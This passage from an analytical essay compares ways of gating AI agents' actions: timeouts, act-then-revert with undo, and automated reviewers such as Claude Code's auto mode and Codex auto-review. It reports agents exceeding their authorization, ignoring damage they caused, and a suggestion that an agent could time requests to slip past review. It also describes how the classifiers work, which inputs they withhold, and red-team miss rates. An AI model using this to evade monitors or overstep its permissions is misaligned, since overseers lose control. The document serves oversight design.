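Scerri and colleagues also tested randomly generated groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. In 70% of cases, the best strategy transferred control more than once. When the cost of waiting rose very slowly, it was usually best to give the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When the cost rose fast, it was typically best to ask that person briefly and then let the agent act. Longer sequences of transfers were useful mainly when the cost rose at a moderate rate.

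In another test, they varied the penalty for postponing a meeting and counted the situations in which Friday would ask its user. It asked most often when the penalty was intermediate. When the penalty was small, a mistake did little damage, so Friday could decide alone. When it was very large, Friday could be confident that it shouldn't postpone. Once the expected reply time became long enough, Friday stopped asking.

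A company may not need such elaborate planning if its decisions are all alike. Electric Elves also chose presenters for research meetings by auction, and conditions hardly changed from one auction to the next. The researchers replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited a set time for the human team leader and then chose a presenter. The planner had closed three real auctions with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left. In a replay of those auctions, the short program closed them with 26%, 20% and 23% left.

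### When to stop waiting

Scerri and colleagues note that the best moment to take back control can be found by differentiating the formula for expected utility. The result is a rule simple enough to use by hand. Let *r* be the rate at which a reply arrives, in replies per hour. (The previous section used the same letter for the catch rate, which is a different quantity.) Let *G* be the gain from having the person decide instead of the default, and *w*(*t*) the hourly cost of delay after *t* hours. In the next minute of waiting, the expected gain is *r* × *G*/60 and the cost is *w*(*t*)/60. So the software should keep waiting while

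*r* × *G* > *w*(*t*).

Suppose that replies arrive at a rate of two per hour, so the average wait is 30 minutes, and that the manager's decision is worth $100 more than the default. Waiting then has an expected gain of $200 an hour. If one agent is held up and delay costs $50*t* per hour after *t* hours, the cost of waiting equals the gain at four hours, which is the right time limit. If four agents are held up and delay costs $200*t* per hour, the limit is one hour.

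Assuming a constant reply rate, a one-hour limit would apply the default answer to about one request in seven. A four-hour limit would apply it to only about one in 3,000, so the choice of default would hardly matter.

The retailer can use the same figures to decide whether to postpone the sale. If it can move the whole sale back by an hour when the one-hour limit arrives, delay costs start again from zero and the new limit is two hours after the original request. The extra chance of a reply is worth about $57 after delay costs, so the retailer should postpone if doing so costs less than that, and otherwise apply the default.

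The rule assumes that replies keep arriving at a constant rate and that delay costs rise. If the hourly cost is flat and below *r* × *G*, the rule never ends the wait, which matches the first of the three results above. A sudden loss, such as the supplier's hold lapsing in the fourth hour, needs separate treatment. The time limit has to leave someone enough time to extend the hold before it lapses.

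A long silence suggests that the person is away. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the manager is at work and replying at the usual rate, and a 10% chance that the manager is off for the day and won't reply. After an hour without an answer, the chance that the manager is at work has fallen to about 55%. That lowers the effective reply rate and shortens the four-hour limit to about 84 minutes and the one-hour limit to about 42. A calendar can also change the limit. If it shows that the manager's meeting ends at 3:00, the reply rate will jump then, and a rule based only on the chance of a reply in the next minute would end the wait too soon at 2:50.

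The reply rate also depends on how many requests a person has to answer. Scerri and colleagues treat each decision separately, but they note that a user given many decisions at once is less likely to reply promptly to any of them. A time limit based on last month's reply times could therefore be too short or too long after the company adds more agents.

### Silence is not consent

Failing to answer a request isn't the same as approving it, since the manager may be on a plane or the request may have gone to a spam folder. If the default is "proceed", the gate stops an action only when someone objects in time, so it gives no protection when nobody is looking. In the four-agent example, about one price cut in seven would go live unreviewed while the manager was at work, and all of them would during a holiday. An agent that could choose when to ask might also learn that requests sent at night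 always succeed.

This objection is right about any action that could do serious damage, but it applies to only one of the four defaults, and a time limit doesn't require that one. The default can depend on the action. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), a design for agents that do scientific work, lets the user choose among three levels of autonomy. At the highest level, the user authorises every class of risk in advance, but the software still never approves a high-risk confirmation or a permission request by itself.

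Electric Elves let users set similar limits. For example, a user could forbid Friday from acting alone in the five minutes before a meeting, or from moving a meeting to lunchtime. The planner found the best strategy that obeyed those rules, and avoided earlier steps that might lead to a forbidden one.

Under the stopping rule, no single setting suits every action. In the previous section's example, reviewing a database deletion was worth $1,000 more than letting it go ahead, and reviewing a minor price change was worth $1 more. With two replies an hour and a delay cost of $50*t* per hour after *t* hours, it makes sense to wait 40 hours before proceeding with the deletion but less than three minutes before proceeding with the price change. For the deletion, though, refusing is the better default. The time limit can then be short, because refusing doesn't put the data at risk and the agent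 can ask again the next day.

Letting the price change proceed when nobody answers is defensible, but the approval step then only gives the manager a chance to object. The record should show that nobody answered and which rule allowed the change, so that nobody later mistakes the silence for approval. The company also has to sort its actions by more than their type. A 5% price cut and a 90% price cut use the same tool call, but only the first should go live without an answer from the manager.

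## The case for acting first and undoing mistakes

If a retailer lets a small price cut go live when the manager hasn't answered within an hour, it could instead publish the cut immediately and let the manager object later. This policy is called act-then-revert.

Acting first is attractive because most approval requests should be approved. Suppose 2% of an agent's proposals are harmful. An approval gate then delays 980 good actions in every 1,000 to give a reviewer the chance to stop 20 bad ones. If the company can easily undo those 20, the gate adds a lot of delay for little protection.

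Most agent actions appear to be reversible. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that about 0.8% of agent actions looked irreversible. That figure is a judgement based on how the actions looked, and a small share of actions can still cause most of the damage.

The share of proposals that are acceptable depends on the work. *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often an automated check left a model's output unchanged. For following instructions, writing code and solving maths problems, the share was commonly above 60 to 80%. For tasks involving tools, some checks left only 10 to 13% unchanged. The revised outputs weren't necessarily wrong to begin with, but a company should measure its own agents before assuming that 98% of their proposals are fine.

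Reviewing afterwards can also give the reviewer better information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging or leaking files, or of flaws that would let them do so. In 31 of these, the approval request told the user too little. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Once the script has run on a protected copy, the user can see which files it changed. *GoEX* (2024), an early design for running agents this way, called the approach "post-facto" validation and combined it with an undo function and limits on the damage an agent could do.

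### Two ideas from database research

Database designers faced a similar choice decades earlier. Two programs that change the same records at the same time can leave them inconsistent, so databases usually use a lock, which makes one program wait until the other has finished. Kung and Robinson (1981), in *On Optimistic Methods for Concurrency Control*, pointed out that most of this waiting may be unnecessary. If two programs each pick one of *n* records at random, they need a lock only about once in every *n* transactions.

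Their alternative, optimistic concurrency control, has three phases:

1. Read: the program reads what it needs and makes its changes on private copies, while the system records which items it has read and changed.
2. Validate: when the program finishes, the system checks whether the changes could conflict with anyone else's.
3. Write: if there is no conflict, the private copies become the shared version. Otherwise the system discards them and the program starts again.

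The test for a conflict is whether the result matches what the database would contain if the transactions had run one at a time, in some order. In the simplest version, transaction *j* passes if, for every transaction *i* that finished writing after *j* began,

(items written by *i*) ∩ (items read by *j*) = ∅.

The check confirms that no other program has changed anything that *j* relied on. A program could fail this check many times, so Kung and Robinson let one that keeps failing run alone while the others wait.

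The retailer could use the same method by having the publishing agent prepare the new web page privately while the manager decides. But publishing the page before the decision goes further than Kung and Robinson's method, which never shows unvalidated changes to anyone else. They treat even returning the answer to a query as a write that must pass validation first.

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, took the step of letting others see unfinished work. They were concerned with transactions that last so long that their locks hold up everyone else. A saga splits such a transaction into short steps, each of which takes effect as soon as it finishes. Each step *T* has a compensating step *C*, which offsets it if the saga cannot be completed. If the fourth step fails, the system runs

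*T*₁, *T*₂, *T*₃, *C*₃, *C*₂, *C*₁.

Steps are undone in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For example, a retailer would cancel an advertisement for a sale before releasing the stock reserved for it. Undoing a step doesn't erase it, so after a refund, the customer's bank statement shows both the charge and the refund.

Companies already accept this kind of risk to avoid delay. *Building on Quicksand* (Helland and Campbell, 2009) describes databases that confirm a customer's transaction before copying it to a backup site. If the main site fails before the copy is made, recent work is lost or staff have to repair the records by hand. Waiting for the distant copy would prevent this rare loss but slow down every transaction, so most installations don't wait.

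### Working ahead of the answer

The least risky way to act first is to start on the next step and discard the work if approval is denied. In *Speculative Actions*, Ye, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) have a fast model guess what a slower model, a tool or a person will answer, and the system begins the next step based on that guess. In five chess runs of 30 steps each, the system guessed three possible moves while a player was thinking and began working out the reply to each. One of the three guesses was right 54.7% of the time, and the games took 19.5% less time. In a simulated online shop, the system correctly predicted between 22% and 38% of the tool calls that a customer's next message would require.

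An approval is easier to guess than a chess move, because the answer is usually yes. Let *q* be the chance that a guess is right, and let guesses arrive at rate *α* and real answers at rate *β*. For a long job in which every step waits for an answer, Ye and colleagues show that the share of time saved approaches

[*q*/(1 + *q*)] × [*α*/(*α* + *β*)].

A model can guess in seconds, while a manager may take an hour to respond, so the second factor is close to 1. If the manager approves 98% of requests, always guessing "yes" would save about 49% of the time. Guessing one step ahead can save at most half the time, but guessing many steps ahead raises the limit to about *q*, which is 98% here.

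The formula assumes that discarded work has no visible effects outside the system. Ye and colleagues therefore exclude actions such as placing orders or deleting records, unless the system can reverse or repair them. The publishing agent could draft the page and the advertising agent could write the ad copy, but neither could release anything.

The Sherlock system runs later steps while an automated check of an earlier output continues in the background. If the check changes that output substantially, the system discards the affected work and returns to the last verified output. This reduced running time by up to 48.7% compared with waiting for the checks. If a person took hours to approve a step, continuing in the meantime would save more time, but a rejection would also mean discarding more work.

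Two newer designs limit what can run early. In *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), a cheap model looks things up freely, and a stronger model steps in before any action that changes something. A mistaken lookup does little harm because the system can delete it from the agent's history. *AOSpec* (2026) lets actions run early in an isolated copy of the environment. It uses the result only if the agent later requests exactly the same action and the original environment hasn't changed. This is a stricter form of Kung and Robinson's validation, since even a change unrelated to the action counts as a conflict.

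### Undoing changes to files

Acting first and undoing mistakes suits coding agents well because their work consists mostly of changing files. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user accepts them. After each command, the agent sees which files have changed and can return to an earlier snapshot. Reading a password can't be undone, so YoloFS still asks for approval before an agent opens files in protected locations, and it refuses access if nobody answers.

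The researchers gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage, such as a formatting tool that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, the agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the damage as part of the task, such as when a script copied a project to a new folder and deleted the original. The real files were still intact, so a user could have rejected the changes, but the test didn't involve real users, who might also have missed the damage.

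On 112 routine tasks, Claude Code stopped for the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it. It succeeded on 99% of the tasks with YoloFS and 98% without it. OpenAI's Codex, which used a sandbox, also averaged 0.4 stops per task. The stop counts exclude the final review, when the user looks through the changes and decides whether to keep them.

This kind of work has become easy to undo. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) gives each agent its own branch of the files, and discarding a branch adds almost no overhead. *DeltaBox* (2026) saves and restores an agent's files and memory within milliseconds. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's context along with its environment but keeps information from the failed attempt for the agent to use on its next try.

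*Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) reports a performance overhead of 14.5%, or about 1.8 seconds per operation, for its rollback system. The main limit it identifies is that restoring files cannot undo a web request. If an agent has rented a cloud server, someone has to send the provider another request to shut it down.

### Compensating for external effects or holding them back

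*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to agents. In its travel example, separate agents book a flight, a hotel and a train, and each booking comes with instructions for cancelling it. The system records which bookings depend on which, and uses that record to work out what to cancel if the flight falls through.

The SagaLLM tests show why this record should be kept outside the model. In one scheduling problem, an accident at 1:00 triples travel times to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver set out for the airport at 1:00, although he had already arrived there at 12:40 under the original schedule. An agent that loses track of what has happened can't reliably undo it. But the study is weak evidence that SagaLLM solves the problem, because it covers only four planning problems, describes the results case by case without success rates, and involves no real bookings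 to cancel.

In *Atomix*, Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) tested a system that combines compensation and delay, sorting tool calls by whether it can reverse them. When an agent books a trip, Atomix makes the refundable reservations immediately but holds the confirmation email, telling the agent that the message is in a queue. Once the agent has finished, the system closes the list of actions and checks that no earlier unfinished work affects the same bookings. It then either commits and releases the email, or aborts, discarding the email and cancelling the reservations in reverse order. A developer can add another check just before the commit, which could be a manager's approval.

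In one experiment, researchers gave each tool call a 30% chance of failing while agents worked on simulated customer service tasks. With Atomix, agents finished 17 of 30 tasks (57%) correctly and left no stray effects. Six of the alternatives had success rates between 0% and 7%, but restoring a checkpoint and trying again worked nearly as well, with 16 of 30 (53%).

The second experiment distinguished between those two methods. The system had to abort 500 jobs, each with an email that should not be sent if the job was aborted.

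| Method | Emails sent by mistake, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation alone | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix, with the irreversible action wrongly classified | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

All of the methods delivered the 500 intended emails. Two methods besides Atomix also sent no unintended emails, but they needed more code for each tool. The result therefore supports holding back irreversible actions, whichever software does it. It also shows that this approach depends heavily on classifying actions correctly. Like the commit adapter in *Guarded Commits*, Atomix can control only the calls that pass through it.

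### When waiting costs less

The choice between waiting and acting first can be put as a comparison of average costs. Let *W* be the cost of waiting, *p* the chance that an action is harmful, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *L* the full loss from a harmful action. Let *R* be the cost of undoing one, and *d* the share of harmful actions that someone discovers while undoing them is still possible. (In an earlier formula, *d* was the hourly cost of delay.)

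If the company waits, it pays for the delay and for the harmful actions that the reviewer misses:

*W* + *p*(1 − *c*)*L*.

If it acts first, it pays to undo the mistakes it finds in time and suffers the full loss from the rest:

*p*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

Waiting is cheaper when

*W* < *p*[*dR* + (*c* − *d*)*L*].

Suppose that *p* is 2%, *c* is 60%, *R* is $2,000 and *L* is $50,000. If nothing can be undone, *d* is zero and waiting is worth up to $600, which matches the formula in the case for waiting. If the company finds 90% of mistakes in time, the right-hand side is −$264, so no delay is worthwhile. The value of waiting reaches zero when *d* is 62.5%, slightly above the reviewer's catch rate.

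This comparison favours acting first, because it assumes that nobody undoes a harmful action after a reviewer has approved it. A sensible company would keep looking for mistakes either way. If later checks find the same share *d* of the mistakes that the reviewer missed, waiting costs *W* + *p*(1 − *c*)[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*], and it is cheaper when

*W* < *pc*[*dR* + (1 − *d*)*L*].

The table shows the longest delay worth accepting, in dollars, under both assumptions.

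| Share of mistakes found in time | No checks after approval | Same checks after approval |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $600 | $600 |
| 30% | $312 | $427 |
| 60% | $24 | $254 |
| 90% | None | $82 |
| 100% | None | $24 |

If checks continue, a short wait always has some value, because preventing a mistake saves the cost of undoing it. But a good way to undo mistakes reduces the value of waiting from $600 to $82 or less, and just a few minutes of delay in a busy pipeline may cost that much.

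The hardest number to estimate is *d*. Of the cases with known outcomes that Zhong and colleagues collected, 31% were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were partly or wholly unrecoverable. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because people are more likely to report disasters than small mistakes. But they suggest that a company shouldn't assume a *d* of 90% before it has built and tested a way to undo its agents' actions. Detection was less of an obstacle, since 83% of users noticed the harm immediately in the reports that covered this. The agents were much worse at noticing it, and in 68% of the cases where their reaction was known, they carried on as if nothing had happened.

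Both *d* and *R* change while a mistake is live. The longer it takes someone to look, the fewer mistakes are still reversible and the more each one costs to undo. A company that lets agents act first therefore still needs a prompt reviewer. If the manager is away for a week, a wrong price can stay on the website for a week.

### Undoing the retailer's price

Suppose the product normally costs $60. The publishing agent posts the proposed price of $40 on the website at 9:00. The manager sees it at 11:00 and decides it should have been $50. By then, customers have ordered 120 units.

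| Effect | What the retailer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Price on the website | Change it to $50 within seconds | Other websites may still list the old price |
| 120 orders | Honour them, giving up $10 on each, or cancel and refund them | Lost income or annoyed customers |
| Advertising campaign | Correct or cancel it, perhaps for a fee | People who saw it expect to pay $40 |
| Customers' screenshots | Apologise, or extend the offer | The screenshots |

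A saga would undo the latest step first, so it would deal with the orders before the price. But customers will keep ordering while the website shows $40, so the retailer has to correct the price first. Undoing steps in reverse order works only if nobody outside the system is still adding new ones.

If the retailer honours the orders and pays $300 to correct the campaign, the mistake costs $1,500. With a 2% chance of such a mistake, the average cost is $30 per price cut. If a two-hour wait would cost $100 in sales, publishing first is better, even though the screenshots are permanent.

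A misplaced decimal point could make acting first the worse choice. At $4, all 500 units might sell before 11:00, and honouring those orders would cost the retailer $23,000 compared with selling at $50. Even a 1% chance of this is an expected loss of $230, which is more than the cost of waiting. Cancelling the orders would be cheaper, but it may not be allowed everywhere, and it would annoy 500 customers who could have screenshots of the price.

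### What compensation leaves behind

The screenshots illustrate the main objection to acting first, which is that compensation cannot remove what other people have already seen or built on. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring the earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the agent or its user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A published price fails the third condition as soon as a customer loads the page.

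Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes.

| Class | Meaning | Share of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes nothing outside the agent | 62.1% |
| Restorable | Meets all three conditions | 5.8% |
| Compensable | A further action gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | Needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 7.3% |
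| Irreversible | Nothing can recall or offset the effect | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are in the irreversible class. This is compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%, which is a share of the actions agents took, not of the tools available to them. An agent may read a hundred files for every email it sends. The classes are uncertain. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the ratings with help from an AI system, only half of the new ratings matched the original list, and nearly all the others put the tool in a more serious class.

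Undoing an agent's action can destroy work done after it, even when no outsider is involved. In one experiment, an agent edited a file and then a colleague edited it too. Restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work in all eight cases. A more careful method compared the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version. It removed only the agent's change when the edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the file for a person to sort out when they were on the same line. In a database test, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added. Both the file restore and the table deletion worked as designed. These tests were small and artificial, and did not include simultaneous edits.

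One reply is to hold back the external effects, as Atomix does. This works well for a confirmation email, since the agent can finish its work before the message goes out. It doesn't help much when the external effect is the purpose of the action. If the retailer's new price is held back until the manager approves it, the price change still has to wait for approval. Holding back effects also can't guarantee that several irreversible actions happen together. If Atomix sends one message and the next one keeps failing, it can only report what went out.

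Another option is a short cancellation window, where the price goes live ten minutes after the agent proposes it unless someone objects. This is the "proceed" default with a shorter time limit. At the earlier rate of two replies per hour, a manager would answer within ten minutes only about 28% of the time, so a window that short is better suited to automatic checks, such as whether the price is below cost. The retailer could also publish the price immediately but wait an hour before charging cards or shipping, which would make orders cheaper to cancel.

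The most cautious reply is to act first only where someone has tested the undo under the conditions in which the agent works. Waghmare and Sufi found that reopening a closed browser tab restored unsaved text in a simple form in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. The standard way to undo a change in Git, the version control system, worked in the ordinary case, but if the agent's change had completed a merge, the undo lost the record that a merge was in progress. If a colleague had added a later change, the same command removed the colleague's change from the history and left the agent's in place.

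This restriction may leave few actions that can skip approval. Waghmare and Sufi applied their classes to recordings of 1,209 harmless agent runs. Their system would have requested approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 under a simple rule of asking before any change. Saving a copy of each eligible file beforehand would have avoided one request. The runs simulated jobs in areas such as customer service, where many actions affect other people. The YoloFS results suggest that coding agents have more to gain, because most of their work can stay in a private copy until someone accepts it.

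An agent's mistake can be undone only if the means of undoing it survives, and PocketOS's backups did not. Zhong and colleagues note that Git's history has a similar weakness because it sits in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete. YoloFS doesn't let the agent decide whether to accept or discard changes, and a company that lets agents act first likewise needs to keep its backups outside their control.

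## The case for an automated reviewer at routine gates

Letting an agent act before approval works badly when outsiders see the effect at once, and someone still has to check for mistakes soon afterwards. An automated reviewer would ease both problems because it can answer within seconds. Its supporters want software to decide the routine cases and leave the few serious ones to people.

Suppose the retailer's manager gets 60 price changes a day, 57 of them small and ordinary. Under this policy, the software handles those 57 and the manager reviews the other three. This is better than asking the manager every time if the software stops at least as many bad changes among the 57 as the manager would have, and if the manager judges the three at least as carefully as before.

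### Rules written in advance

The simplest automated reviewer is a list of rules. The retailer could let the software approve any price cut of up to 10% that leaves the price above cost, and send the rest to the manager. Such a rule produces the same result every time, and it would have sent the $4 price, with its misplaced decimal point, to the manager before any customer saw it.

Rules work less well when people write them too broadly. OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a documentation page for Codex, recommends approving exact commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests, and warns against approving everything that begins with "python", because a Python script can do almost anything. Many users write rules that broad. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of people using the command-line version in June 2026 had written a rule that let some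 shell commands run without asking. It gives figures of 43% for rules like the Python one and another 5% for rules that allow any shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. In 80 of the 290 incident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the user had let the agent approve its own actions.

People outside software tend to make the opposite choice. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused every action and blocked 59.6% of the bad ones. For a second group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the person, including all seven bad ones, of which the group blocked 53.9%. A third group wrote standing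 rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and blocked 39.6%. The rule writers chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had settled very little in advance, and when the assistant did ask, they approved two-thirds of the bad actions. Some of the rule writers were recruited later, so the assignment wasn't fully random.

### How auto mode works

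A list of rules can't determine whether the user wanted a branch of code deleted. Claude Code's auto mode leaves that judgement to a classifier, a model used only to allow or block proposed tool calls.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that auto mode doesn't check file reads or actions that one of the user's narrow rules allows. Auto mode suspends very broad rules. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead unchecked, since the user can inspect and reverse them through version control. The classifier checks everything else, including shell commands, web requests and attempts to start another agent.

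The classifier works in two stages. The first is fast and answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, the model reviews the same tool call again and reasons before it answers. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff, the first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second stage also raised the share of bad actions that the classifier let through, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

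The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier calls. Leaving out the explanations prevents the agent from arguing its way past the check, and leaving out the results keeps the classifier from reading instructions that an outsider has planted in a web page or file. The drawback is that if an agent cancels a job by its number, the classifier may be unable to tell whose job it is.

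Pipelines with several agents need extra checks. When an orchestrator gives work to a second agent, its instruction appears where the user's message normally would, so whatever the second agent does can look authorised. Auto mode therefore runs the classifier on the handoff, while it is still clear that an agent, not the user, chose the task. The classifier runs again on the second agent's whole history when the results come back, but then it only attaches a warning.

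When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually keeps working. It receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than try to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, control returns to the person. If nobody is attached to the session, the process ends. An overnight pipeline can therefore still stop at 2 a.m., and its owner needs a plan for the hours until someone notices.

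According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan by 12 November 2026. Sessions run from a script or through Anthropic's developer toolkit, as many agent pipelines are, still start in manual mode.

### Auto-review in Codex

According to OpenAI, auto-review changes only who answers when Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, and does not give Codex additional permissions.

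The reviewer is a second Codex agent. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it receives the results of tool calls and the main agent's visible updates, and it can look things up without changing anything. It does not receive the main agent's hidden reasoning. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews, end the agent's turn. A user can approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks that retry too and may refuse again. Codex reports a timed-out review separately from a refusal and tells the agent that a timeout doesn't prove the action unsafe. Cursor's question tool lacked that sort of signal and falsely reported that the user had skipped the question.

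*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of an automated reviewer with 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After the seven refusals, Codex found a safer route four times and stopped for the user three times. Manual approval would have stopped it 720 times. The reviewer also refused 90.3% of the artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their own testers misled the reviewer, and that it never checks what happens inside the sandbox.

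An automated reviewer can remove nearly all of the waiting. Whether it makes the pipeline less safe depends on how well people were reviewing before.

### The 1,053-person experiment

Anthropic published the largest direct comparison of human and automated review in August 2026. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run, and recorded the tester's answer. Anthropic then tested auto mode on the same commands.

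People refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to calculate how many commands both stopped, each stopped alone, and neither stopped.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The database deletion example in the case for waiting assumed a reviewer who caught half of the mistakes, which justified ten hours of delay at $100 an hour. At a catch rate of 13.6%, however, the review is worth $272 and justifies less than three hours. Adding such a reviewer after the classifier is worth about $11, or seven minutes of delay, because the testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

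Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This decline looks like fatigue, but fatigue within the session can't explain most of the failure, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands at the start. They may have arrived with the habit of clicking "approve", found the prompts hard to understand, or not cared much about a test environment.

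That last possibility is the main weakness of the experiment. A developer whose own database is at stake might read more carefully than someone paid to finish a task. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better. The developer Simon Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it entirely believable that auto mode beats constant prompting, but notes that 11% of the commands still got through and wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. To match auto mode's 89% catch rate, people working on their own projects would have to catch more than six times the 13.6% that people caught in the experiment. The size of the gap in ordinary work remains unknown.

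### Approval rates and flagged sessions

Anthropic's data on real use is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval.

A reviewer can approve nearly every request without making a mistake. If 2% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves the other 98%, and OpenAI's automated reviewer approves about 99% of requests. Rejecting a plan also differs from rejecting an action, since a user may turn down a safe plan because they prefer another design. Still, the 39% shows that people do engage when asked about the goal and the approach, which they understand, rather than one line of shell code. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes approval of individual actions as already under strain and lists reviewing plans before execution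 among the alternatives. With plan review, the retailer's manager would approve the whole sale, including its price, stock and advertising, in one decision.

Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

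Flagged sessions aren't a random sample, so neither figure estimates how often ordinary sessions go wrong. Users also chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their most dangerous work. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who does this whenever a session touches production infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions would contain more serious harm even if manual review worked better.

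### What automated reviewers miss

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks testing auto mode for Anthropic by attacking it. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of the attacks at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. The second round included attacks that Anthropic had never had access to, so the improvement didn't come only from tuning the classifier to known attacks. Apollo designed its attacks to find weaknesses, and Anthropic warns against reading 7% as the miss rate in normal use.

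Independent tests on ordinary but vague requests gave much worse results. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 tasks that left unclear which jobs, files or branches the agent could touch. An early version of auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded what the user had authorized. Over a third of all changes never reached the classifier, because the agent made them by editing files inside the project.

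Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, used the same tasks to find out why. They tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. Of 143 actions that went beyond what the user had authorized, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old files but didn't say it could delete only the user's own. When the researchers added the missing rule in a sentence and resubmitted the same actions, the reviewers did far better.

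| Product | Bad actions allowed, original request | Bad actions allowed, rule stated | Good actions blocked, original request | Good actions blocked, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Switching to a stronger model didn't help in the same way. Claude Code's misses fell, but only because the stronger model declined to answer, which the software counts as a block. Even with the rule stated, Codex approved 16 of 30 actions that it had itself rated as poorly authorised and medium risk, usually on the grounds that the damage would be small or reversible.

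These results are compatible with the 89%. The commands in Anthropic's experiment were obviously dangerous, while most of those in Yang's test were wrong only because they broke an unwritten rule. A human reviewer who knew the rule would have had an advantage. But the simplest remedy is to write the rules down, which also helps the agents. In 384 complete reruns with the rules stated, none of the three agents proposed an action that went too far. The researchers took their rules from the answer key, so real rules will be less complete. The retailer could at least tell the pipeline that no agent may quote a price publicly before the manager approves it, which would have given a reviewer grounds to block the advertising agent's booking.

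Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, and some of its customers make the same exception for messages to other people. Both kinds of action have external effects that nobody can take back. Vorwerck reports that an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own code but reads every code review before it goes to a colleague, and that a manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages.

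### Change approval in software companies

Companies argued about approval gates long before they had AI agents. Many require a change advisory board, a committee from outside the team, to approve each change to live software. DORA, a research programme that surveys software professionals about how their teams work, tested whether this helps.

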